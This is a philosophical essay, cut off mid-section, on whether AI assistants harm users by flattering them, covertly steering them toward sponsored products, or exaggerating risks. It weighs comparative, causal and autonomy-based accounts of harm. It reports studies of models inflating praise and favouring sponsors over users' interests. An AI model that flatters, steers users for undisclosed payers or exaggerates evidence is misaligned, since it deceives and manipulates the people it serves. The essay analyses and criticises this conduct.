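# Whether AI systems that influence what users believe and choose can harm those users

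## Three cases of AI influence and the terms needed to judge them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that answer questions, give advice and comment on people's work in ordinary language. Their answers change what users believe and choose. Much of that change is welcome, since users learn facts, correct mistakes and find products they want. But an assistant can also influence users by flattering them, slanting its advice towards whoever pays for it, or playing on their fears. If a user then loses money or falls ill, almost everyone agrees that the influence did harm.

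People disagree about cases where no such loss appears. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because manipulated people do not control their own behaviour. On a rival view, manipulation that causes nobody any loss is harmless. The dispute matters in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, points out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

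### The cases

The steered buyer has narrowed her search to two laptops that suit her equally well and cost the same. One maker pays the company behind her AI assistant to favour its laptop. The assistant recommends that laptop without mentioning the payment. She buys it and is content with it.

The flattered writer pastes a short story into an AI assistant and asks for an opinion. The story is weak, but the assistant calls it excellent, and he is pleased. He never submits it anywhere, so no editor rejects it.

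A smoker asks an assistant what cigarettes are doing to her. The assistant exaggerates the danger well beyond the evidence, which scares her into quitting. A year later, she is healthier as a result.

These people are invented and their stories are simplified, but real AI systems behave in similar ways. ChatGPT now carries advertisements on its free and low-cost tiers, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa examine in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested what language models (the systems underneath such assistants) do when a company's interest conflicts with a user's. Most of the models sacrificed the user's interest in a range of situations. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. A buyer who follows that recommendation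 loses money. The steered buyer's case is harder to judge because her two laptops cost the same.

Models have overpraised other writers' stories too. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for feedback on about 1,300 short stories. The researchers had damaged three quarters of the stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or machine-translating the text into German and back ten times. They told every model to call a story perfect as it stood if it had no problems. Even the most discriminating model gave nearly half of its "perfect" verdicts to damaged stories. All eight models are old now, but newer ones still overpraise, as figures below show.

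*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes situations like the smoker's, in which paternalistic persuasion seeks good ends, such as healthier behaviour, but may use manipulative means to reach them.

### Influence, persuasion, flattery and steering

Influence is any change that a system's output makes to what a person believes, wants, feels or does. The term is neutral and includes, for example, a person learning a train time from a system's correct answer.

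Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons and evidence to weigh. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it requires that the persuader's goals are open, that the facts and reasons are sound, and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. All three cases fail this test, each in a different way. The buyer does not know whose goal the advice serves. The writer receives a verdict that the story does not support. The smoker gets a good reason to stop, but in an exaggerated form.

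Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or any means other than good reasons, but without force or threats. Influence by force or threat is coercion. This definition of manipulation is rough, and philosophers dispute every attempt to make it exact.

Flattery is agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the facts support. Researchers call it sycophancy when AI systems do it, though they use the word loosely. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely over which behaviours count. Inflated praise of a user's writing is a recognised form, but the experts disagree about replies that only soften criticism or leave out faults. So if the assistant had warmly passed over the story's weaknesses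 without false praise, many of them would hesitate to call that flattery.

How much praise is too much? Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn the question into a subtraction. Leaving aside their separate treatment of praise for the person, the effort and the result, the excess in a reply is

X = max(0, P − W)

where P is the amount of praise the reply contains and W is the amount the situation warrants. W rises with the gap between the quality of what the user produced and what one would expect from that user, and it levels off for very good work. Praising a child for adding five and five may be right, while the same praise to a mathematics professor is flattery. By this measure GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of its responses and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate depends heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of responses to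 chemistry questions and in 41.9% of responses to users' moral reasoning, where no answer key exists. A short story is closer to the second kind of material.

The measure needs a human standard, and people differ about it. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged the same replies and reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.58). The example of the flattered writer assumes that the story is weak, but people could disagree about the quality of a real story.

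Steering is directing a user towards one option for a purpose that nobody has disclosed to them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) shows why the purpose matters with the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may serve the person's interests if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. The user reads the same words in either case and has no way to tell which purpose the prompt serves.

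AI systems can steer users' choices effectively, at least in the laboratory. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The share rose to 61.2% among readers who talked to a chat model instructed to push those titles, and fewer than one in four of these readers reported noticing any bias.

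### Three accounts of manipulation

Whether the buyer was manipulated or merely steered depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most proposed definitions under three headings.

On one account, manipulation changes what people do by bypassing their conscious deliberation. An influential version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, takes a similar view, stressing tactics that obscure the influencer's intentions. The steered buyer fits this account because she weighs the advice without knowing the one fact that would make her suspicious of it. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call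 that manipulation. Broadening the account to include any non-rational influence would also count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which work largely through emotion but are not obviously manipulative.

A second account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone adjusting a victim's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal. This covers the writer, who ends up with a false belief about his story and pride based on that belief. It also seems to cover the smoker, since her fear is greater than the danger warrants, although this depends heavily on how the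 account is worded. The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds that the person must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically, or probably in the circumstances, goes against their self-interest. On her version, it is doubtful that anyone manipulated the smoker. The standard counterexample to trickery accounts is charm, since someone can charm a friend into doing a favour without planting any false belief or misplaced emotion.

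On the remaining account, manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion, that adds an unwelcome consequence to refusing. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who lets a patient see that the doctor will be displeased if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but intimidated, and agrees to take it. Misdirection is a counterexample to this account, because a manipulator can draw someone's attention to the wrong thing without pressuring them. None of the three users is under this kind of pressure. A companion app that responded to every attempt to log off with reproaches would fit this account better.

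Several philosophers join the accounts with an "or", but that doesn't explain why trickery and pressure should both be called manipulation. Felicia Ackerman and, more recently, Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept. Sophie Gibert argues that we don't need a definition to address moral questions about manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition and proposed four dimensions along which the candidates vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone is also disputed. Gibert's approach seems the sensible one for the three cases, because what was done to each user is clear enough to judge without settling what to call it.

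### What "no measurable damage" can mean

Measurable damage is an observable loss, such as a loss of money, health or happiness. The claim that an AI's influence did no measurable damage can apply to three different situations.

When no harm from an AI system has been recorded, perhaps nobody measured it, as is usual outside the laboratory. The missing record is then very weak evidence that no harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence about how widespread or effective AI manipulation is in the real world. One reason, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that outsiders need the owner's permission to monitor a deployed system, and owners rarely grant it when the results could embarrass them. Laboratory studies are also limited because, as Akbulut and colleagues observe, researchers may not inflict real harm on participants. Their own study of 10,101 people therefore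 uses changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harmful outcomes.

The effect may also have been too small for a study to detect. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered each reader a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen. If steering had left people with books they did not want, more of the steered readers should have taken the money. The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the five versions of the experiment, with no statistically significant difference between any two. The researchers conclude that steered readers valued their choices at least as much as readers no model had tried to persuade.

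That reads a little too much into the result. With roughly 400 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss a true difference of three or four percentage points. The one-dollar offer is also a crude measure, since around two thirds of all participants preferred the dollar to their book. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average. A steered reader stood to lose the fit between a book and their particular taste, and a one-dollar offer is poorly suited to detecting that loss. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion, against 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to resentment at the attempt to persuade. The disclosure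 may also have given some readers a reason to reconsider how well the book suited them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Finally, some influence leaves people no worse off, or even better off, even when it comes from a system known to flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to an AI model improved people's accuracy on average wherever a question had an objectively correct answer. It also made them more confident in their final choices. The paper does not rule out that flattery does more damage where a person's identity is at stake, as in politics.

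The distinction matters because better measurement could settle the first two situations. The claim that an assistant's influence harmed a user in a way nobody has yet recorded, or too slightly for the study to detect, is an empirical one. Only the third situation, in which the user loses nothing, raises the philosophical question by itself. The steered buyer fits it because the case stipulates that her laptops are equally good, and so does the smoker, who gains. The writer's case is less certain. An honest reply might have led him to revise the story and learn something, in which case the flattery caused a loss that nobody measured, but it might equally have led him to give up writing.

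### Harm, wrong and four positions

Harming someone means setting back their interests, the things they have a stake in, whether or not they notice. Wronging someone means violating a duty owed to them, which may leave them worse off, just as well off or even better off.

Four positions compete over the three users:

- Influence harms a user only if it leaves that user worse off than they would otherwise have been (the comparative account of harm).
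- Losing true belief, or autonomy (the capacity to govern one's own life by one's own judgement and values), is itself a harm, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm to distinguish it from outcome harm.
- Such influence wrongs the user and need not harm them.
- The harm lies in risk, in dependence, and in small effects that add up over many conversations and many users.

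## The view that a user is harmed only if left worse off

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the comparative account exactly: an event e harms a person S overall if and only if S would have been better off had e not occurred. To apply the definition, one imagines a situation as close as possible to the actual one, except that e does not happen, and asks whether S fares better there. If W stands for S's well-being, the definition also gives an amount:

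harm of e to S = W(without e) − W(with e)

A negative result means that e benefited S.

The definition includes the word "overall" because one event can be bad for a person in one respect and good in another. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) gives the example of a parent who uses moderate force on a child resisting a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not overall.

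### Why the account is popular

If harming someone meant leaving them worse off than they were before, some helpful acts would count as harmful. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The comparative account applies that reasoning to a single person.

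The view also allows for degrees of harm. Hanna accepts that preventing someone from getting a large benefit harms them more than preventing a small one. He also mentions a modified version on which a loss has to reach a certain size before it counts as harm. That would be a convenient way to set aside the many tiny effects that any adviser has.

Supporters can add that the account avoids counting all influence as harm, since much influence that falls short of rational persuasion benefits people. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate where argument would be useless or make things worse. One of his examples is calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation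 can go ahead. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he adds that politeness often depends on manipulation.

Sarah Buss defended a similar view in 2005. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she holds that manipulation and deception are often benign and even valuable, and her best-known example is the cultivation of romantic love. Martin and Strudler reject her view of how deception affects autonomy, but agree that seduction is sometimes morally fine.

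Cohen and Buss write about whether manipulation is bad or wrong, so they support the comparative account only indirectly. If they are right, anyone who holds that all manipulation harms its target has to accept that a lot of ordinary tact and courtship does harm. Opponents can accept this and say that the tactful host harms the nervous guest slightly, but that the pleasant evening outweighs the harm. They can also object that Cohen uses "manipulation" very broadly.

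A better argument for the account, at least in the case of the steered buyer, comes from Hanna's suspicion that people moralise harm. He thinks we are quicker to call an act harmful if we already believe it was wrong or badly meant. He cites a comparison by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which a boulder harms the person it hits in the same way whether it fell or somebody pushed it. Suppose the buyer's assistant had chosen between the two laptops by tossing a coin, and had recommended the one she in fact bought. Nobody would say that the coin toss harmed her. The maker's payment makes the recommendation look much worse, but she ends up with the same laptop at the same price.

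Supporters of this view can still object to manipulation in general. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objects partly on grounds of welfare, because manipulation overrides people's own choices about their lives, and they usually know better than an outsider what suits them. If so, manipulation will often leave them worse off, though not necessarily every time.

### Which alternative to compare with

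The account depends on what would have happened otherwise, and with AI assistants there are several candidates. Take a user whose well-being is 60 after a conversation with a flattering assistant. With no assistant it would have been 55. With an honest assistant it would have been 65. Compared with no assistant, the conversation did the user 5 points of good. Compared with an honest assistant, it did 5 points of harm. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale this precise.)

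The company that runs the assistant would defend 55 as the baseline. It could argue that the user would have had nothing without its product, and that a company is responsible for the difference its product makes. If falling short of a better product counted as harm, every product except the best possible one would harm its customers. A critic would defend 65, because the company chose how its assistant behaves and could have made it honest. The company's baseline would also allow an assistant that is useful enough at other tasks to give any amount of bad advice without counting as harmful, so long as the user's total stayed above 55.

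Immerman proposes three tests for a baseline. It should hold constant whatever the event did not bring about, such as the patient's disease. It should replace the event with something neutral, because almost anything looks like a benefit compared with something terrible. And it should keep harm separate from obligation. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what they should, but still harms the dog.

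The critic's baseline fails the last of these tests if the critic chose it because the company owed its users honesty. Immerman's own proposal is to compare what someone did with their having done nothing to the person. Whether this favours the company depends on what the user would have done next. It seems to if the user would have stayed at 55. But if the user would have taken the same question to a candid friend, the assistant's silence might have led to 65 as well.

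Eggleston defends a baseline of this kind and accepts its uncomfortable consequence in a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A scientist is about to put a victim through agony and hands a visitor a panel of a hundred buttons. Pressing no button leaves the agony at its maximum, button 99 reduces it very slightly, and each lower number reduces it further, down to button 0, which prevents it. The visitor presses 99. Norcross thinks this obviously harms the victim. Eggleston replies that it benefits the victim a little, and that only a monster would choose it. A company that relies on the 55 is in a similar position, though with far less at stake. It may be entitled to say it benefited the user, but that is a weak defence if it could easily have done more.

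Norcross concludes that no baseline is correct in itself, and that the context of a conversation determines which alternative an act should be compared with. On his view, the company and the critic could both be saying something true. Eggleston objects that someone could then say, "Yesterday I truthfully called the act a harm, but it was not one," which sounds like a contradiction.

Researchers who study AI systems have to choose a baseline. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two: a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion does harm if the user or another human is worse off overall than in at least one of these worlds. By that definition, the flattering assistant harms its user, because 60 is less than 65.

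Much of the disagreement disappears, however, once we specify which event e is. If e is the whole conversation, then without e there is no assistant, and the relevant figure is 55. If e is the flattery, then without e the same assistant answers honestly, and the relevant figure is 65. Someone can consistently hold that the conversation benefited the user and that the flattery in it did harm, just as a meal can nourish a diner while its excess salt does damage. The company's figure measures the effect of having the product, but users who complain of flattery are usually asking about the effect of the flattery itself.

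Even then, a difficulty remains because language models usually produce their replies with an element of chance. If this flattering reply had not appeared, the most likely alternative might have been another flattering reply, worded a little differently. In that case the comparative account, taken literally, implies that no single reply harms the user. It gives the critic's answer only if e is the assistant's tendency to flatter, or the company's decision to release it in that state.

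### When the influence changes what the user wants

So far each outcome has had one score, but influence can also change how the user would score it. In a variant of the steered buyer's case, the sponsored laptop is thinner and the other has a longer battery life. She cares mainly about battery life until the assistant talks her into caring about thinness. Without that influence, she would have bought the other laptop and kept her old preferences.

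| | Sponsored laptop | Other laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her earlier preferences | 60 | 70 |
| Scored by her later preferences | 75 | 65 |

The assistant left her 10 points worse off by her earlier preferences and 10 points better off by her later ones. A third method scores each outcome by the preferences she would have in it, which gives 75 with the assistant and 70 without it, a gain of 5. That method assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which is doubtful.

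Neither the user's earlier preferences nor their later ones are obviously the right ones to judge by. If the earlier preferences always decide, a teacher who brings a bored pupil to love mathematics gets no credit for the pupil's later enjoyment. If the later preferences always decide, a system that was good enough at changing what people want could never harm anyone, because its users would end up approving of whatever it had done to them. The second result is clearly worse, because the more powerful a system's influence was, the more completely it would be excused.

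The literature on harm has little about this case. The nearest discussion is in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), where Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that anyone who claims an event was harmful must justify their choice of utility function, meaning the scores they give to the outcomes. They usually take the affected person's own scores, but they allow that a parent's scores may be the right ones for judging whether refusing a child ice cream does harm. Choosing between the scores of the buyer's earlier and later selves is the same kind of choice, and their method leaves it to whoever applies it.

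One solution is to score both laptops by an independent standard, such as what the buyer would want if she were fully informed. That requires taking a position on what well-being is, and supporters of the comparative account have often counted it a strength that they need not take one. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that this neutrality is an illusion. She relies on other cases, but the buyer's changed preferences seem to support her, because the formula cannot produce a number until somebody decides whose scores to use.

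### Preemption

Now suppose that the laptops are equally good but the sponsored one costs 100 dollars more. The assistant steers the buyer to the sponsored one, but if it had not, an advertisement would have persuaded her to buy the same laptop at the same price. She would have paid the extra 100 dollars without the steering, so on the comparative account the assistant did not harm her. The advertisement did not harm her either, because it had no effect, so the account seems to imply that nothing harmed her even though she overpaid.

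Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one cause acts before another that would have done at least as much damage. The usual example, which Immerman discusses in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, is a basketball coach, Bobby Knight, who chokes a philosopher. Knight has been learning to control his anger, and without that training he would have dismembered the man. The comparative account therefore implies that the choking did not harm him. Neil Feit, who defends a version of the account, calls results of this kind "disastrous".

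This problem could realistically arise with AI assistants. If several companies offer flattering assistants, each can argue that its users would otherwise have gone to a rival and heard the same praise. Each might be right, and the account would then imply that none of the companies harmed its users, however badly those users fared.

Immerman's baseline handles the Knight case, because the philosopher would have been fine if Knight had done nothing to him. Hanna instead compares the act with what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same basic intention. Without the intention to hurt, Knight would presumably have left the philosopher alone. Both repairs help when the worse alternative is something the same agent would have done. As they stand, neither removes the advertisement from the comparison, because it would have steered the buyer whatever the assistant did or intended.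 In *The preemption problem*, Johansson and Risberg (2019) examined a range of such repairs and concluded that none works.

A supporter of this view can still accept the result. Someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, skinning the pedestrian's knee, has done no overall harm because something worse was about to happen. Perhaps the buyer should think of the assistant in the same way. But unlike the push, the steering didn't save anyone from anything.

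### Failing to help

Bradley's other main objection concerns omissions. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the comparative account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

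The flattered writer's case can take the same form. Suppose the assistant had given no false praise and had only kept quiet about the story's faults, and that criticism would have made him a better writer. The comparative account makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's silence harmed him or just failed to help him.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, and Hanna both try to answer the objection that this account treats failing to benefit someone as harming them. In Klocksiem's version of the case, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks we assume that Archie was never likely to hand it over. On that assumption, the situation in which Jughead gets the hat is remote, and Archie merely fails to benefit him. Hanna replies that this depends on Archie's reasons. If Archie changed his mind only because of a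 passing critic's mockery, Jughead came close to getting the hat.

Hanna defends the account by arguing that it covers events, and that doing nothing may not be an event. When someone does change their mind, he is willing to call that change a harm. He argues that if the Joker harmed Robin by changing Batman's mind, then Batman's change of mind also harmed Robin, because the Joker's efforts affected Robin only through that change.

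De Villiers-Botha thinks that Hanna's defence rewards the wrong people. Under it, a Batman who never thinks of helping Robin does no harm, while a kinder Batman who considers helping and decides against it may do some. Her objection also applies to assistants that write out their reasoning before they answer. An assistant that drafted a criticism of the story and then deleted it might have harmed the writer, while one that never looked for faults would not have, which makes the defence a poor principle for designing such systems.

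Knox and colleagues say that they do not count a failure to benefit as harm. Their second baseline makes this hard to maintain, because it counts a user as harmed if they are at 60 but would have been at 65 with a better-designed companion. That user seems to have missed a benefit.

### Two repairs, and a proposal to drop the concept

One response is to define harm by what an event causes. On the causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be in a bad state. This deals with the advertisement, because the assistant caused the overpayment whatever else was waiting to cause it. The difficulty is saying what a bad state is, and Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, find a counterexample to each of the main answers:

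- If a bad state is one that is bad in itself, such as pain, then painlessly killing someone does not harm them.
- If it is a state worse than the person's earlier one, then a mother who drugs her recovering child, so that he stays exactly as ill as he was, does not harm him.
- If it is a state the person would be better off not being in, then Batman harms Robin by giving him very good golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him even better ones.

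The drugged child is the most useful of these cases for thinking about the flattered writer. If the writer was about to improve and the praise kept him where he was, he is no worse off than before, but the praise has still deprived him of that improvement. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines two of the answers, counting both a loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harm.

Johansson and Risberg propose a much simpler account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it adversely affects that person's well-being. They do not analyse "adversely affects" any further, but argue that we understand the phrase well enough to see that it does not depend only on what would have happened otherwise. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if something at least as bad would have happened without it. By the same reasoning, the assistant adversely affected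 the buyer who overpaid, even though the advertisement would otherwise have left the buyer at least as badly off.

This definition gives sensible answers in the puzzle cases but is less useful in a dispute, because the company and the critic can both accept it and still disagree about whether flattery that leaves a user at 60 has adversely affected that user. Johansson and Risberg concede that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals. They count it as an advantage that the account leaves unclear cases unclear, but that is little help to someone who has to decide whether an assistant did harm.

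Bradley calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks moral theory should replace it with better-behaved concepts. This idea is quite attractive in the case of the user at 60. We can say that the conversation left the user 5 points better off than having no assistant and 5 points worse off than having an honest one, without omitting any fact about the user's well-being. But those comparisons don't settle which of the two differences anyone should answer for. People would still have to argue about that without using the word "harm", and laws that require proof of harm would still need a definition of it.

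### A formal model with a default

Beckers and colleagues think that the tools for defining harm have improved since Bradley gave up on it. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that show how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person, and each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1. They then add a default utility d, the level against which to judge the actual outcome. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

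- H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative act, caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

The definition of strict harm adds condition H3, which requires the actual outcome to be no better than the one that would in fact have followed from the alternative act.

The ordinary test of whether an act caused an outcome is to change the act, let everything else follow, and check whether the outcome changes. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of "caused", due mainly to Halpern, that also permits holding some other variables at their actual values.

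We can apply this to the buyer who overpays on the assistant's recommendation but would otherwise have been persuaded by an advertisement. Let R = 1 if the assistant recommends the expensive laptop, and T = 1 if the advertisement persuades her. The advertisement persuades her only if the assistant doesn't recommend the laptop, so T = 1 − R. She overpays if either R or T is 1. Overpaying has a utility of 0.6, and paying the normal price has a utility of 0.7, which is also the default. In fact R = 1 and T = 0, and she overpays.

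H1 holds because 0.6 is less than 0.7. On the ordinary test, changing R to 0 changes T to 1 and she overpays anyway, so she is not harmed on the comparative account. But the advertisement did not in fact persuade her, so the definition permits holding T at 0. With R = 0 and T = 0 she pays the normal price, so H2 holds and the steering harmed her. H3 also holds, because without the recommendation she would actually have ended up at 0.6, which is no better.

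This is real progress on preemption, but it helps less with the baseline problem, which returns as a disagreement about the default, d. If we rescale the earlier example so that the flattered user is at 0.60, the flattery did no harm if the default is 0.55 but did harm if it is 0.65.

Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default and regard this flexibility as a strength. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, because the defaults differ. If expectations also set the default for AI assistants, widespread flattery would lead people to stop expecting honesty. The default would then fall, and the same flattery would no longer be harmful. Avoiding this would require a default based on what users are entitled to expect, but that brings back the moral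 question Immerman wanted to keep out of the definition of harm.

### The three cases

On the comparative account, the steered buyer as originally described is unharmed, because her well-being is the same with the steering as without it. The formal model gives the same result, because no better outcome was available. But this conclusion also assumes that well-being consists of things like money, health and contentment. If making one's own choices on honest information is itself part of a good life, she is worse off than she would have been, and the comparative account implies that the assistant harmed her. The account is compatible with both views of well-being.

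Whether the flattered writer was harmed depends on what the praise is compared with. It left him slightly better off than no reply would have, because it gave him some pleasure. Whether it left him worse off than an honest reply would have depends on whether criticism would have improved his writing or made him quit, which we don't know.

Whether exaggerating the risks of smoking harmed the frightened smoker depends on what would have happened otherwise. Hers looks like the easiest of the three cases because she is clearly better off than if she had never asked: her better health far outweighs a period of fear. But the true risks of smoking are grave, and an accurate answer might have been enough to make her quit. In that case, the exaggeration only added to her fear and harmed her slightly. If only the exaggeration could have made her quit, it did her a great deal of good.

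## The view that losing autonomy or true belief is itself a harm

People who think the assistant harmed the steered buyer usually believe that well-being includes more than things like money, health and contentment. They hold that governing one's own life and believing what is true are good for a person in themselves, so a user who loses some of either is worse off even if her finances and mood are unchanged.

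### Feinberg's account of interests

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, treats harm as a setback to interests. Even an earthquake can do harm in this ordinary sense, although lawyers usually reserve the word for cases in which somebody has invaded an interest. Feinberg distinguishes two kinds of interests. Ulterior interests are a person's ultimate goals, such as raising a family, solving a scientific problem or producing good novels. Welfare interests are interests in the means people need whatever their goals are, including health, a minimum income, emotional stability, freedom from groundless anxiety, and some freedom from interference.

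On this view, setting back a person's interests harms them, and people have an interest in governing their own lives and in believing what is true. An AI system that manipulates or flatters its users would therefore harm them by setting back those interests, whatever happens afterwards.

Most of the disagreement is about the claim that people have these interests, which Feinberg's two categories support to different degrees. True beliefs and sound judgement look like welfare interests, because someone who plans a career or a holiday on false information will probably do worse. But the welfare interests Feinberg describes are mostly minimums, such as minimal intellectual acuity and a certain amount of freedom from interference. One slanted laptop recommendation does not push anyone below a minimum. Treating autonomy and true belief as welfare interests therefore gives a good reason to worry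 about heavy or prolonged influence, but a weak one to worry about a single conversation.

Ulterior interests better explain how a single conversation can harm a user, provided the user has a relevant goal. The flattered writer may well have the ambition that Feinberg mentions. If he wants to write well and to know whether he does, a false answer directly sets back his interest in knowing. But most users have no such goal about most subjects. Anyone who says that all manipulation harms its target therefore needs a further argument that autonomy and truth are good even for people who don't particularly care about them.

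### Arguments for counting these losses

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't remove a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also thinks that people in modern societies need autonomy to live well, and that autonomy requires independence from manipulation. Together these claims would explain how a buyer who chose between two laptops using an unreliable recommendation could lose something, even though both remained on sale at the same price. Still, "perverts" is a strong word for what happened to her, since she weighed the recommendation as sensible shoppers do.

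Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) argues against the idea that what people don't know can't hurt them. Nagel thinks it is a misfortune for a man if his friends betray him behind his back and are polite to his face, even if he never finds out. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it would be odd to say betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes us unhappy. Richard Chappell's blog post *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009) gives a milder example, in which someone subtly mocks you and you don't notice. You and the people who care about you still have reason to hope this doesn't happen.

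These examples make it plausible that an unnoticed event can be bad for someone, but they give less support to the claim that false belief is bad in itself. The man in Nagel's example has lost real friendship, which matters far more than his mistake about it, whereas the writer had no friendship with the assistant to lose. Everyone also has many false beliefs about things like the lengths of rivers, and these beliefs hardly seem to be misfortunes.

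Noggle (2025) argues in *Manipulation* that all ordinary manipulation, including flattery, works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or a choice against the person's own better judgement. On this view, which he calls the Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. An attraction of the view is that it can explain why some manipulation is worse, since some mistakes are much worse than others. For example, believing that a weak story is excellent matters more to someone about to give up a job to write than to someone who writes for fun.

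The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, while a mistake doesn't seem to be one. If the assistant had praised the story through an innocent error, the writer would have ended up with the same false belief. A theory of harm should treat the two cases alike, as with Bradley's boulder. But this suggests that the sense of violation comes from something other than the harm.

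Seana Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, redefines harm as involving a significant gap between a person's will and their experience, life or circumstances. Harm in this sense need not leave the person worse off overall. In her example, a rich man drops gold from an aeroplane as a gift to strangers, and a piece breaks someone's arm. The gold is worth a fortune, so the injured man is better off on balance, but the gift has still harmed him.

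Shiffrin's definition fits the buyer fairly well, since she wanted advice based on the laptops' merits and got advice that somebody had paid for. It fits the writer less well, because the gap between the story he wanted to write and the one he wrote existed before he consulted the assistant. The praise hid that gap and may have stopped him from closing it. The definition also runs into the problem of changed preferences, because an assistant could close the gap by talking him out of wanting to write well.

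### Process harm and outcome harm

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. People can normally notice an influence and allow for it, as a shopper does when he knows the salesman is on commission. Hidden influence prevents this, so people act for reasons they can't recognise. The three accept that a benefit may justify the harm. For example, they think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, but that better diets might outweigh the harm.

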